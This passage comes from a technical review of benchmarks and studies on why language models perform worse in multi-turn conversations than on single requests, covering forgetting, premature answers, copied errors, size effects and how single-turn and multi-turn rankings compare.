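The second was a translation task in which the user supplied a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and the model had to translate everything received so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did at least as well as when they received the whole document at once, apparently because each message extended the answer without changing the rest of it. The result is weaker evidence about recall, since a model could copy its earlier translations without going back to the German.

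Liu and colleagues go further and argue that early answers are reasonable. Developers train models to be helpful, and a user with a vague request usually wants a provisional answer more than a series of questions. The trouble starts when the user adds a fragment without objecting to that answer, and the model takes this as approval. They express the argument as a sum over everything the user might want:

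P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

A model's performance depends on its ability to do a task once it knows what the task is, and on its ability to work out what the user wants. A single-turn control mostly measures the first ability, so the multi-turn gap should come from the second.

However, the formula doesn't rule out forgetting. A model that has forgotten the melting snowballs will be wrong about what the user wants, so forgetting lowers the second factor too. The paper also argues that the missing details are absent from the conversation. That may be true of many conversations with real users, but in these tests the user has supplied every detail by the end.

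Their experiment with a memory tool is better evidence. Mem0, a system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later, raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. Having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request raised it to 73.9. The second model also received general rules drawn from earlier failures, but it could get the details of each problem only from the conversation. Most of the information was therefore still available, and GPT-4o-mini had failed to combine it properly. Mem0 may have missed some facts, so a little forgetting is still possible.

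If a model's early answers cause the loss, removing them should raise its scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using finished piecemeal conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model rewrite the last reply. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100 over 2,973 conversations. In a smaller sample the gain was about 7 points, and it was the same when "Acknowledged" was repeated to match the length of the original reply, so the shorter history doesn't explain the improvement.

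The 2.7-point gain is small compared with the 26 points that models lost in the original study, although the models and scoring differ. This suggests that a model's own replies are only part of the problem. But deleting them also removes useful context, such as the question that a user's "yes, that's right" was answering. Li and colleagues therefore also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, though most individual replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvements may be luck, since each conversation had several chances to improve and the results of piecemeal conversations vary from run to run.

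### TurnWiseEval and the request that stands alone

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of early answers by making every request complete. Its benchmark, TurnWiseEval, takes a request from AlpacaEval, a single-turn chat test, and puts related questions before it. Each conversation has up to eight user messages and at most about 4,700 tokens. In one example, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport. The final message asks the model to describe, as a commentator, the winning play in the last seconds of a championship game. The model could answer this well without having seen the first question.

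A language model wrote the earlier questions and GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, so every model tested receives the same fixed history. The researchers inspected all 64 turns that an automatic check flagged as possibly incoherent, then rewrote 22 and removed 39.

The model under test writes only the last reply, and GPT-4.1 compares it with two answers to the same request, both written without the conversation history. The "Absolute" score is the length-adjusted percentage of cases in which GPT-4.1 prefers the reply to GPT-4's answer. The "Self" score is the same percentage measured against the model's own answer.

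The Self score works as a control because it compares the model with itself. If the history had no effect, the two replies would be like two attempts at the same request, and the judge would prefer each about half the time, whether the model is strong or weak. A score under 50% therefore means that the judge tends to find the model's replies worse after a conversation. A score above 50% is possible if the model makes good use of the earlier discussion.

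Nine of the ten models had win rates under 50%, and the average was 42%. A win rate measures how often one reply beats another, not by how much, so this average doesn't mean that models lost 8% of their ability. If the judge slightly prefers most of the single-turn replies, the win rate can be low even though a user would hardly notice the difference.

The Absolute score is less sensitive, because a model that is much better than its opponent can get slightly worse and still win nearly every comparison. On average, the ten models scored only about two points lower than on AlpacaEval. GPT-4.1, for example, beat the older GPT-4 in 82.5% of cases with a conversation history and 83.4% without one, but its Self score was only 42%.

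The earlier replies in these conversations are good, which might make the test too easy. Graf and colleagues checked this by having the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo write them instead. The Self scores of six versions of one 7B model changed by at most two points. Other models may be more sensitive to weaker replies, and no model in this check had to continue from its own mistakes.

The Self score may also reflect more than the effect of conversation. It isn't adjusted for length, so a model that gives shorter replies later in a chat may lose to its own longer ones. A reply that sensibly avoids repeating an earlier answer could lose for the same reason. In a training experiment, extra single-turn examples alone raised the 7B model's Self score from 30.1% to 40.2%, almost as much as the multi-turn examples did (41.9%), so much of the improvement did not come from practice in conversation. The scores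 also come from single runs.

### What each design can attribute to lost information

TurnWiseEval can't detect forgetting, because a model that ignored the entire conversation would treat the last message as a new request and score about 50%, better than nine of the ten models. A score below 50% means that the history affected the reply when the model didn't need it. This matters in practice because many follow-up questions stand alone. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that 36.4% of user turns in the real conversations it analysed were self-contained, and that a model's earlier mistakes and habits of style can carry over into later replies.

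The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Must the model use earlier messages? | Possible causes of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Piecemeal tasks, compared with the list form | Yes | Forgotten fragments, early answers, misread intentions, copied errors |
| Piecemeal tasks, with and without the model's replies | Yes | Only the model's own replies |
| TurnWiseEval, Self score | No | Distraction, imitation of earlier replies, changes in length or style |
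| SEQUOR, one constraint from turn 1 | Yes | An overlooked constraint, copied violations, a full context window |

The list control shows that models can solve most of these problems when they have all the fragments in one message, so the loss doesn't come from the difficulty of the problem or from the new wording. But the list removes the separate turns, the model's own replies, and the need to respond without enough information all at once, so it doesn't show how much of the 39% loss in the piecemeal form comes from forgetting.

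SEQUOR comes closer to testing whether models lose information. It has no separate control, but its first turn can serve as the control for the fiftieth. The constraint is complete at turn 1, so models have no reason to guess at missing details, and incomplete requests can't explain the average fall of 26 points. Models copying their earlier violations, or a full context window, could still explain some of it.

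## Do smaller open models lose more, and when do rankings reverse?

Smaller open-weight models usually score lower in conversation than larger ones, but most of the difference is also present on single-turn tests. Whether they also lose more once a conversation begins depends on the benchmark and the model family. On SEQUOR, for instance, the average loss was 26 points, but one 4B model lost 54.5 points and another lost 12.5.

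A ranking reversal occurs when one model beats another on single-turn tasks but loses to it on multi-turn ones. Some small and mid-sized models show such reversals, but most pairs keep their order.

### The Llama 2 reversal in MT-Eval

A well-documented early case is MT-Eval, for which Kwan and colleagues built 168 dialogues, totaling 1,170 turns, around four patterns they had found in real conversations with chatbots. In a recollection dialogue, the first message gives the model either a set of labels for sorting documents or a rule, such as starting every reply with a word that begins with "c", to use throughout. An expansion dialogue asks for several different tasks on one document. In a refinement dialogue, each message adds a constraint, and in a follow-up dialogue, each question builds on the model's latest reply.

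For the first three patterns, the researchers also rewrote every turn as a single message with the same document and instructions. Follow-up questions have no such version, because they depend on what the model has just written. GPT-4 graded most replies from 1 to 10, and simple rules scored the recollection tasks out of 10. These are the averages over the three paired patterns for eight of the 11 models:

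| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 6.31 | 5.82 | 0.49 | 8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 7.10 | 6.45 | 0.65 | 9% |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 7.21 | 5.31 | 1.90 | 26% |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 7.55 | 5.47 | 2.08 | 28% |
| Qwen 7B | 6.86 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 14% |
| Qwen 14B | 7.62 | 6.64 | 0.98 | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.69 | 6.93 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8.28 | 6.78 | 1.50 | 18% |

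Llama 2 chat 13B scored 0.45 points higher than Vicuna 13B on single messages but 0.98 points lower in conversation. Most of that deficit comes from the recollection tasks, where Llama's score fell from 7.51 to 3.66 and Vicuna's only from 6.98 to 6.27. Without those tasks, Vicuna 13B would have led by less than 0.2 points in conversation, and the ranking of the two 7B models would not have reversed.

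The refinement dialogues show a similar weakness. Each one contains two six-turn tasks about a document given in the first message. The Llama 2 models scored 1.55 (7B) and 1.25 (13B) points lower on the second task than on the first. The Vicuna models lost 0.19 and 0.50 points.

Size can't explain this, because the two models in each pair have the same number of parameters. Vicuna's developers made version 1.5, the one tested here, by training Llama 2 further on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The difference in chat training is therefore the most likely cause, although Kwan and colleagues did not test it.

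The other reversal among the open models is less convincing. Mixtral, which has about 47 billion parameters, led the smaller Mistral 7B by 0.59 points on single messages but trailed it by 0.15 in conversation. Mistral 7B was already better at the recollection tasks when they came in one message (8.47 against 7.86). Mixtral stayed ahead on expansion and refinement, though its lead on expansion shrank from 1.90 points to 0.44. Including the follow-up dialogues makes the two models' conversation scores nearly equal, at 7.47 and 7.46.

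Despite these cases, the single-turn ranking of all 11 models predicts the multi-turn ranking fairly well. The rank correlation, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.84. Only eight of the 55 pairs of models change order, and six of those involve a Llama 2 model. Without the two Llama 2 models, the correlation rises to 0.95.

Kwan and colleagues conclude that the size of the loss is unrelated to a model's basic ability. In each of the four families in the table, the larger model lost more points than the smaller one, and in three it also lost a larger share of its score, but the differences for Vicuna and Qwen are too small to mean much.

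### Two changes of rank in Multi-IF

Larger models also changed places in Multi-IF, the three-turn extension of IFEval by He and colleagues. These are averages over eight languages, as percentages:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.7 | 60.9 | 22.8 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6 | 66.8 | 15.8 | 19% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 80.5 | 54.8 | 25.7 | 32% |
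| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 54.2 | 14.6 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.4 | 70.7 | 14.7 | 17% |

Qwen 2.5 72B led Llama 3.1 70B by 1.1 points at the first turn and trailed it by 5.9 at the third. The change is fairly consistent across languages. Qwen led in six of the eight languages at the first turn, but Llama led in seven by the third. In English, Llama's lead grew from 0.9 points to 7.7.

Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, started 11.7 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B but finished only 0.6 ahead. By the third turn, the smaller model had overtaken it in five languages, including English.

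These shifts may reflect difficulty following several constraints at once rather than lost information. Each turn of Multi-IF adds a constraint, and the benchmark has no single-turn control to separate the two explanations.

The wording of the messages might matter too. The first message is an IFEval prompt, while Llama 3.1 405B wrote the second and third. Between the first and third turns, the two smaller Llama 3.1 models moved up in the ranking and the 405B model drew level with the leader. Llama models may follow messages more easily when another Llama model, or the same one, wrote them. He et al. didn't test this, and a small effect would not explain the whole difference between Qwen and Llama.

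### Points lost and share lost

Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.6 points, the fewest of the 14 models in Multi-IF, but it also had the lowest first-turn score and so had the fewest points to lose. The 405B model lost about as many points, but that was 17% of its first-turn score, compared with 21% for the 8B model.

*ChartEditBench* (2026) tests models on editing charts over five turns. The score of the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 2.46 to 1.97, and that of the worst, the 1B open-weight model InternVL3, fell from 1.62 to 1.09. They lost almost the same number of points, 0.49 and 0.53, but these are 20% and 33% of their starting scores. The paper's conclusion that accumulated errors hurt weaker models disproportionately therefore depends on measuring the losses as percentages.

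Relative loss usually measures forgetting better than absolute loss, because a model that overlooks an early instruction in one reply out of ten loses about a tenth of its score whether it is strong or weak.

Neither measure works well for a model already close to the lowest possible score. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested whether models would keep a medical answer, or a decision not to choose one, while a user repeatedly suggested wrong answers. Larger models kept correct answers more often, but they declined the most when the right decision was to abstain, partly because the smaller models were already near random guessing.

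The piecemeal test by Laban and colleagues, which reveals a problem one fragment at a time, shows how the choice of measure affects a comparison by size. These are averages over its six tasks:

| Model | Whole problem | Piecemeal | Points lost | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 24.5 | 19 | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 42.1 | 25 | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 47.3 | 31 | 35.5% |

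The strongest model lost the most points and the 8B model the fewest, but all three lost about the same share of their scores. Laban and colleagues calculated the relative loss for each task and then averaged the results, which gives every task equal weight. The relative losses are 43%, 37% and 39% if calculated from the overall averages instead, which is less favourable to the 8B model.

Laban and colleagues are roughly right to conclude that strong and weak models get equally lost, but the three largest relative losses among the 15 models all belong to fairly weak ones: OLMo 2 13B (49.5%), Claude 3 Haiku (47.6%) and GPT-4o mini (43.8%). Models that rank higher on single-turn score tend to keep a larger share of it, but the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.45, which could be chance with so few models. Some of the weaker models' loss also comes from the rewording of the problems.

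A stronger model can also lose more in both points and percentage. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 fell 22% between the first question and the third, from 75.2 to 59.0, while GPT-4o fell 14%, from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8, but it still gave better answers at every stage, which is what matters to a patient. The scores may have fallen simply because the third questions were harder than the first.

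### Larger models that lose as much as their siblings

Comparing two sizes from one family removes some differences in training, though not all. Graf and colleagues tested three such pairs of open-weight models in TurnWiseEval. In the Self score, which compares a model's replies with and without a conversation, a lower figure means that the conversation did more harm:

| Family | Size | Self score | Change from AlpacaEval to TurnWiseEval |
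|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7B | 38.9 | −5.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32B | 34.0 | −7.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 8B | 53.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 32B | 48.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 40.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 36.5 | −1.4 |

In all three families, the larger model has the lower Self score. The last column, which uses GPT-4 as the opponent, shows the same pattern. AlpacaEval has 805 requests. If TurnWiseEval uses all of them, the margin of error on the difference between two Self scores is just under five points, about as large as the differences in the table. No single pair is strong evidence, but none of the three suggests that small models lose more.

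However, the test would probably miss small models that forget, because its final requests can be answered without the earlier turns and its history contains GPT-4's replies instead of the tested model's own.

*ToolTurns* lets each model continue from its own replies, so mistakes can build up. Gholami and colleagues wrote 2,620 problems that a model has to solve with software tools, such as a sports database or a web search. In one problem, the user has heard that a big game is coming up and wants to know when it is. The model has to find out that the user means the Los Angeles Lakers, in the NBA, in October. Another model, Qwen3 32B, plays the user, revealing such details when asked and making two later requests. A judge decides whether the model has fully met each request.

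These are the success rates of the open-weight models on the first and third requests:

| Model | Parameters | First request | Third request | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 27B | 65.8% | 60.1% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 73.5% | 63.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 120B | 65.2% | 49.0% | 16.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397B | 67.6% | 57.5% | 10.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B | 74.1% | 64.8% | 9.3 |

Larger models did not consistently score higher or lose less. Over all three requests, Gemma 4 31B succeeded 67.5% of the time, and GLM-5.2, about 24 times its size, succeeded 67.9% of the time. Qwen3.6 27B started 1.8 points behind the older Qwen3.5 397B and finished 2.6 points ahead, so the smaller model lost 4.4 points less over the conversation. Each lead is within or barely at the margin of error, but the difference in losses is probably real.

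Some of the losses have causes other than the conversation. The judge receives only the tool results for the current request, so it may reject a correct answer that reuses something the model looked up earlier. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much this lowers the later scores. In 56.1% of its dialogues, GPT-OSS wrote its answer as ordinary text instead of using the required command, which left the request officially unfinished.

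A weak model can also show a small loss in this test. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, lost only 2.1 points, the fewest of the nine models, but had the lowest success rate on the first request (57.6%). It ranked first on a separate score for dialogue quality, which rewards consistency and efficient tool use, but second from last on task success. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23.

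ToolTurns shows that size matters little among mid-sized and large models on its tasks. It includes no open-weight model below 27B, so it does not show what happens at 4B or 8B.

### Where small models do lose more

The best evidence of a size effect comes from the 50-turn conversations in SEQUOR. Canaverde and colleagues give the loss for each model in an appendix. These are the falls in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, in percentage points, for the three families with more than one size:

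| Model | One constraint | Three constraints | One, replaced every 10 turns | Up to three, one added every 10 turns | Changes at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.0 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 81.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 78.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 71.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.0 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 65.5 | 27.0 |
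| Qwen3 235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.5 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 67.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |

Gemma 3 4B lost more than the larger Gemma 3 models under every schedule. When the user added constraints over time, it lost 93.5 points, so it must have met the first constraint at least 93.5% of the time at turn 1 and all three at most 6.5% of the time at turn 50. A model that starts this well is not simply bad at following instructions. With a single constraint, the 4B model also loses 14.5 points more than the 27B model, a gap that their nearly equal IFEval scores don't predict.

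In that family, the benefit of size mostly ends at 12B, since the 27B model did no better under most schedules. In the Qwen3 family, size made no clear difference when the constraints stayed the same. The 4B model lost slightly less than the 235B one, but the gap was well within the margin of error of roughly 11 points. When constraints changed at random, however, the 4B model lost 34 points and the 235B model lost 13. Larger Qwen models may be better at working out which instructions are current. The column for added constraints is less useful for this comparison, because going from one constraint to three lowers a weaker model's score more, even without forgetting.

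Of the two GPT-OSS models, however, the larger one (120B) loses more than the smaller one under four of the five schedules, perhaps partly because its longest conversations exceeded its context window.

In the simplest case, with one constraint, model family made a bigger difference than size. Qwen3 4B lost 12.5 points, while Gemma 3 27B lost 40. These figures don't show what share of its starting accuracy each model lost. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 45% loses 25% of its starting accuracy, while one that falls from 90% to 70% loses more points but a smaller share, about 22%.

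*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks over eight turns. In each task, the user requested changes to a program that had to keep its earlier functions. Llama 3.1 8B declined much more sharply than the larger commercial models and finished far below the 32B open models. The general pattern of losses stayed the same when the researchers counted only the tasks each model had solved at the first turn, which is a fairer comparison of small and large models. That restriction should favour a weak model, because the tasks it can solve are likely to be the easier ones.

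However, model size is often confounded with model age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) measured how the quality of replies to children changed during a conversation. Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B got worse on most measures, but so did Llama 3.3 70B. The newer Gemma 4 31B stayed nearly stable, as did several commercial models. Comparing only Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 4 31B would have made the difference look like an effect of size.

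Newer training can outweigh a large difference in size on COMPLEXIF too. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 4B passed 14.8% of the program-checked tasks, while Qwen3 32B, an older model eight times as large, passed 11.9%. Within the Qwen3.5 generation, though, the pass rate rose with size, from 14.8% at 4B to 22.2% at 27B. These pass rates don't show whether the larger models lose less performance over a conversation.

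Without a single-turn control, the gap between open and closed models on MultiChallenge might also reflect general ability. In Gupta and Siegel's March 2026 results, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 46.10, GPT-OSS 120B 45.34 and Qwen 235B 41.22, all far behind Gemini 3 Pro. The open-weight models were furthest behind on version editing and on using facts the user had mentioned. All three have more than 100 billion parameters, so these results are not evidence about small models.

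### How well single-turn rankings predict multi-turn ones

Most benchmarks that allow a comparison show a strong correlation between the two rankings. Xu and colleagues report the figure for COMPLEXIF, and the other correlations follow from the published scores:

| Single-turn ranking | Multi-turn ranking | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | TurnWiseEval, against GPT-4 | 10 | 0.98 |
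| Whole problems | Piecemeal problems | 13 | 0.95 |
| Multi-IF, turn 1 | Multi-IF, turn 3 | 14 | 0.93 |
| ToolTurns, first request | ToolTurns, third request | 9 | 0.93 |
| MT-Eval, single messages | MT-Eval, dialogues | 11 | 0.84 |
| IFBench | COMPLEXIF | 7 | 0.82 |

The row for piecemeal problems leaves out two of the 15 models because they were not tested on all six tasks. The ToolTurns row is a looser comparison than the others because even the first request may require a few exchanges with the user.

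High correlations are easy to get when the models differ greatly. The ten models score between 16.3 and 88.5 on AlpacaEval, so the best one would fall to the bottom only if it performed far worse in conversation. Only two pairs of models change order in TurnWiseEval, and the AlpacaEval scores within each pair differ by less than two points. GPT-4.1 overtakes GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 Nano overtakes Qwen 3 32B.

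COMPLEXIF has a lower correlation partly because its seven open-weight models score closer together. Gemma 4 12B trails Qwen3.5 27B by 7.0 points on IFBench (37.0% against 44.0%) but leads it by 1.3 on COMPLEXIF. This reversal is weak evidence that a mid-sized model can overtake a larger one in conversation, because IFBench has only 300 prompts and each score has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. The IFBench gap also shrinks to 1.7 points under loose scoring, which ignores harmless additions to a reply. Xu and colleagues found that COMPLEXIF had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with the other three IFBench scores, so most of the apparent disagreement depends on how IFBench counts a pass.

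Single-turn rankings are much worse at predicting which models will lose most. In TurnWiseEval, the correlation between AlpacaEval scores and Self scores is only about 0.39. Li and colleagues also found that five models ranked differently by their scores on whole problems than by their losses. Losses varied most across models on programming and maths, and less on describing tables.

Both findings can be true at once because a reversal requires more than unequal losses. Suppose model A leads model B by *L* points on single-turn tasks, and the two lose *g*ᴬ and *g*ᴮ points in conversation. Then

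A's lead in conversation = *L* − (*g*ᴬ − *g*ᴮ),

and the ranking reverses only if *g*ᴬ − *g*ᴮ is larger than *L*. In Multi-IF, the losses range from 14.6 to 25.7 points, a spread of 11.1. No first-turn lead larger than that could reverse. Mistral Large 2 had the largest loss and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest, but Mistral's initial lead of 11.7 points was just enough to keep it ahead.

Reversals should therefore be most common between models with similar single-turn scores, which are also the models a buyer is most likely to compare. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering with fragments revealed over several turns. Llama 3.3 70B had a moderate lead of 5.1 points over a Gemma model when the whole question came at once, but the two scored about the same in conversation.

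Three mid-sized models changed rank more in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which tests how safely models respond to young users. GLM-4 32B rose from sixth on single requests to first in conversations, InternLM2.5 20B fell from first to third, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The overall correlation between the two settings was 0.73. However, the test measures safety rather than instruction following, and its conversations cover different situations from its single requests, so some of the rank changes may come from the different material.

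The spread of losses also varies by task. When models had to call software tools in the test by Laban and colleagues, they lost between 24 and 62 points, a range wide enough to reverse large leads. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.9 on whole problems, well behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet (95.4) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97.8). When the models received the same problems in pieces, Llama scored 45.5, Gemini 36.3 and Claude 33.3.

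## Why does a model fail to use what was said earlier?

The manager of the flats asked for three paragraphs and got an email with two. At least four different failures could produce that email, and a benchmark would give them all the same score:

| Failure | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off | The request is no longer in the model's input | Compare the length of the input with the context window |
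| Not attended to | The request is in the input but has too little influence on the reply | Move the request closer, or raise its weight inside the model |
| Recalled but not applied | The model could repeat the request, but still writes two paragraphs | Ask the model what its instructions are |
| Overridden | An earlier email already had two paragraphs, and the model copies it | Replace the earlier emails with correct ones |

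These failures can overlap. A model may copy its last email because the original request now has too little influence, and *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) classifies interference from earlier errors as an attention problem. Answering too early, which hurt models in the piecemeal test by Laban and colleagues, can also lead a model to override the request if it keeps building on its premature answer.

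Truncation of earlier turns to fit the context window is the easiest cause to check, and it probably explains little of the loss in MT-Eval. The longest prompt is roughly 3,400 tokens, which fits in Llama 2's window of 4,096. Kwan and colleagues estimated that length from GPT-4's replies, so a model that writes longer replies could have exceeded its window in the longest dialogues, but the average prompt has only 760 words.

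### The worst replies in MT-Eval

To find out why models do worse in conversation, Kwan and colleagues examined the replies whose scores dropped most, taking ten for each of five stronger models in each of the four dialogue types, 200 in all. In 99 of them (49.5%), the model ignored an earlier instruction. In 96 (48%), it followed errors that had built up during the conversation. GPT-4, the judge, had graded the other five wrongly.

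Many of the errors that built up across turns began with a request about a particular paragraph of a document. The model picked the wrong paragraph in the first turn, applied each later instruction to it, and scored badly through the last turn.

This near-even split describes the worst replies and may not hold for ordinary ones. The 99 cases also mix several problems, since a model may have overlooked the instruction or recalled it without applying it. All the models had trouble with instructions that involve counting, such as writing a fixed number of sentences, which can be hard even in a single message.

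### Distance and copied mistakes

To test distance, Kwan and colleagues used refinement dialogues, in which the user keeps adding constraints to a task about a document. They inserted unrelated turns from real chatbot conversations, either before the document or between the document and the requests about it. These are the scores out of 10:

| Model | No unrelated turns | Six before the document | Six after the document |
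|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.79 | 7.65 | 7.97 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.62 | 5.89 | 5.56 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.30 | 6.18 | 5.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.53 | 6.83 | 6.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.90 | 6.89 | 6.33 |

Six unrelated turns after the document lowered the four open-weight models' scores by 0.8 points on average, while six before it lowered them by only 0.14. The conversation gets longer in both cases, so length alone can't explain the difference. A single unrelated turn after the document lowered scores by 0.4 points, which suggests that the interruption matters as well as the distance.

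GPT-4 was unaffected, but newer models did decline in the 50-turn tests by Canaverde and colleagues, whether from distance or from copied mistakes.

To test whether models copy their own earlier mistakes, Kwan and colleagues replaced each model's earlier replies with GPT-4 replies that people had checked. The open models' scores on recollection tasks rose from 3.2–5.3 to 7.0–7.3, though these figures seem to cover only rules for the whole conversation, not document sorting. Refinement scores rose by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Expansion scores hardly changed, probably because each turn is a different task, so a mistake in one does not carry over to the next.

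The result helps explain the earlier finding that Mixtral did worse than the smaller Mistral 7B in conversation. On the recollection tasks, Mixtral trailed by 2.0 points when both models continued from their own replies, but by only 0.2 when both continued from correct ones. Most of Mixtral's deficit on these tasks therefore came from its own earlier replies.

Correct replies do two things at once, however. They remove mistakes, and they give the model good examples to imitate. Another experiment shows how strong imitation can be. The model had to sort documents into categories after a history of similar documents, whose labels were either correct or random. These are the percentages it sorted correctly:

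| Model | No history | Correct labels | Four random labels | Nine random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 98 | 96 | 82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 75 | 81 | 62 | 28 |
| Qwen 14B | 94 | 94 | 68 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 94 | 96 | 80 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88 | 95 | 60 | 54 |

Correct labels raised accuracy by 4 points on average, and nine random labels lowered it by 30 points. Only the labels differed, so this is causal evidence that wrong replies in the history lead to more wrong replies. The test is harsher than most real conversations, where some of the earlier replies would be right. A model might also reasonably treat the random labels as what the user wants, since the user never objects to them.

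### Remembering an instruction and still breaking it

A model may also fail to follow an instruction that is still available to it. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) presents MultiTurnInstruct, about 1,100 dialogues in which later requests depend on earlier ones or conflict with them. Han built it after finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.81 on the second turn of MT-Bench when given the whole conversation and 7.80 when given only the latest message. The similar scores are surprising because some of those messages ask the model to rework its first answer.

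The nine tasks fall into three levels: retrieving earlier information, tracking changes and resolving conflicts. In one of the conflict tasks, the user mentions a diet or an allergy in the first message and later asks, for example, which recipe on a list has the fewest calories. The correct answer is the lowest-calorie recipe that the user can eat. In another conflict task, the user asks the model to keep something secret, then makes a request that could lead it to reveal the secret.

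A separate task measures recall by asking the model to repeat an earlier instruction, such as the third. The answer's BLEU score measures how much its word sequences overlap with those of the original instruction, and a score of 1 means the two match. GPT-4o averaged 0.821 and scored 1 on 61% of the items. Yet its scores on five of the nine tasks fell as the conversation got longer. Han concludes that models can retrieve instructions accurately but have trouble keeping track of and following them.

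Models that were better at repeating instructions generally did better at tracking changes, switching between tasks and giving reminders when a condition was met. The link was weaker for tasks involving secrets, personal preferences and conflicting priorities. For secrets, the scoring may be part of the reason, because any reply that doesn't contain the secret passes, even if the model has lost track of it.

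The recall task is also easier than recalling an instruction while writing a reply, because its prompt names the instruction to find, whereas a request for a recipe doesn't mention the allergy. A model that can repeat an instruction when asked has access to the text, but it may not have retrieved it while writing the reply that failed. A stronger test would ask the model to state its instructions immediately after it broke one. The clearest single case of a model retrieving a detail but failing to apply it is still Grok 4.5 in Hy-MultiTurn, which took the cat into account but recommended toxic flowers anyway.

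In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for lost information inside models that process sound. The user's first spoken message had a background noise such as rain, and a multiple-choice question about the noise came either immediately or after unrelated turns. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni, dropped from 70% to 56% accuracy in the longest conversations. Its accuracy on questions about spoken facts dropped less, from 92% to 84%.

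The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the noise from the model's hidden state (the list of numbers it computes at each token) at the end of the question. In the longest conversations, when the model answered wrongly, the classifier still picked the right noise out of ten 48% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of the information was therefore still present when the model failed, but the traces were weaker, since the classifier reached 70% over all cases. Results may differ for written instructions, and a model can't always use the information that a classifier can extract.

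### When earlier replies help

Ye and colleagues tested how earlier replies affect a model by giving 17 configurations the same conversations with three kinds of history. These are the average shares of weighted credit on three of the Hy-MultiTurn task types, as percentages:

| Task type | Model's own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory (a fact mentioned in passing) | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
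| Constraint synthesis (values that keep changing) | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Action suppression (holding back until a condition is met) | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

On constraint memory, a good earlier reply can clearly state a rule that the user only hinted at. Ye and colleagues found that strong replies to the remark about cat hair said that plants must be safe for pets, which made the fact easier to find 40 turns later. Models' own replies helped much less, raising scores by an average of three points over having no replies and improving only nine of the 17 configurations. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 13.8 with its own replies, 18.8 with none and 54.3 with GPT-5.5's.

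On constraint synthesis, removing the model's own replies from the history, which preserve outdated values, raised the average score by 14 points. Kimi K2.5 in thinking mode rose from 43.0 to 74.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 50.1 to 73.9. Claude Opus 4.6, already at 87.8, did not improve. GPT-5.5's replies did no more harm than having no replies, so the damage comes from what the replies contain rather than their mere presence.

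This is also causal evidence, because the researchers changed the replies and kept the user's messages the same. The figures for individual models are uncertain, since they come from one run, one judge and about 35 tasks of each type. The 14-point average is much less likely to be due to chance.

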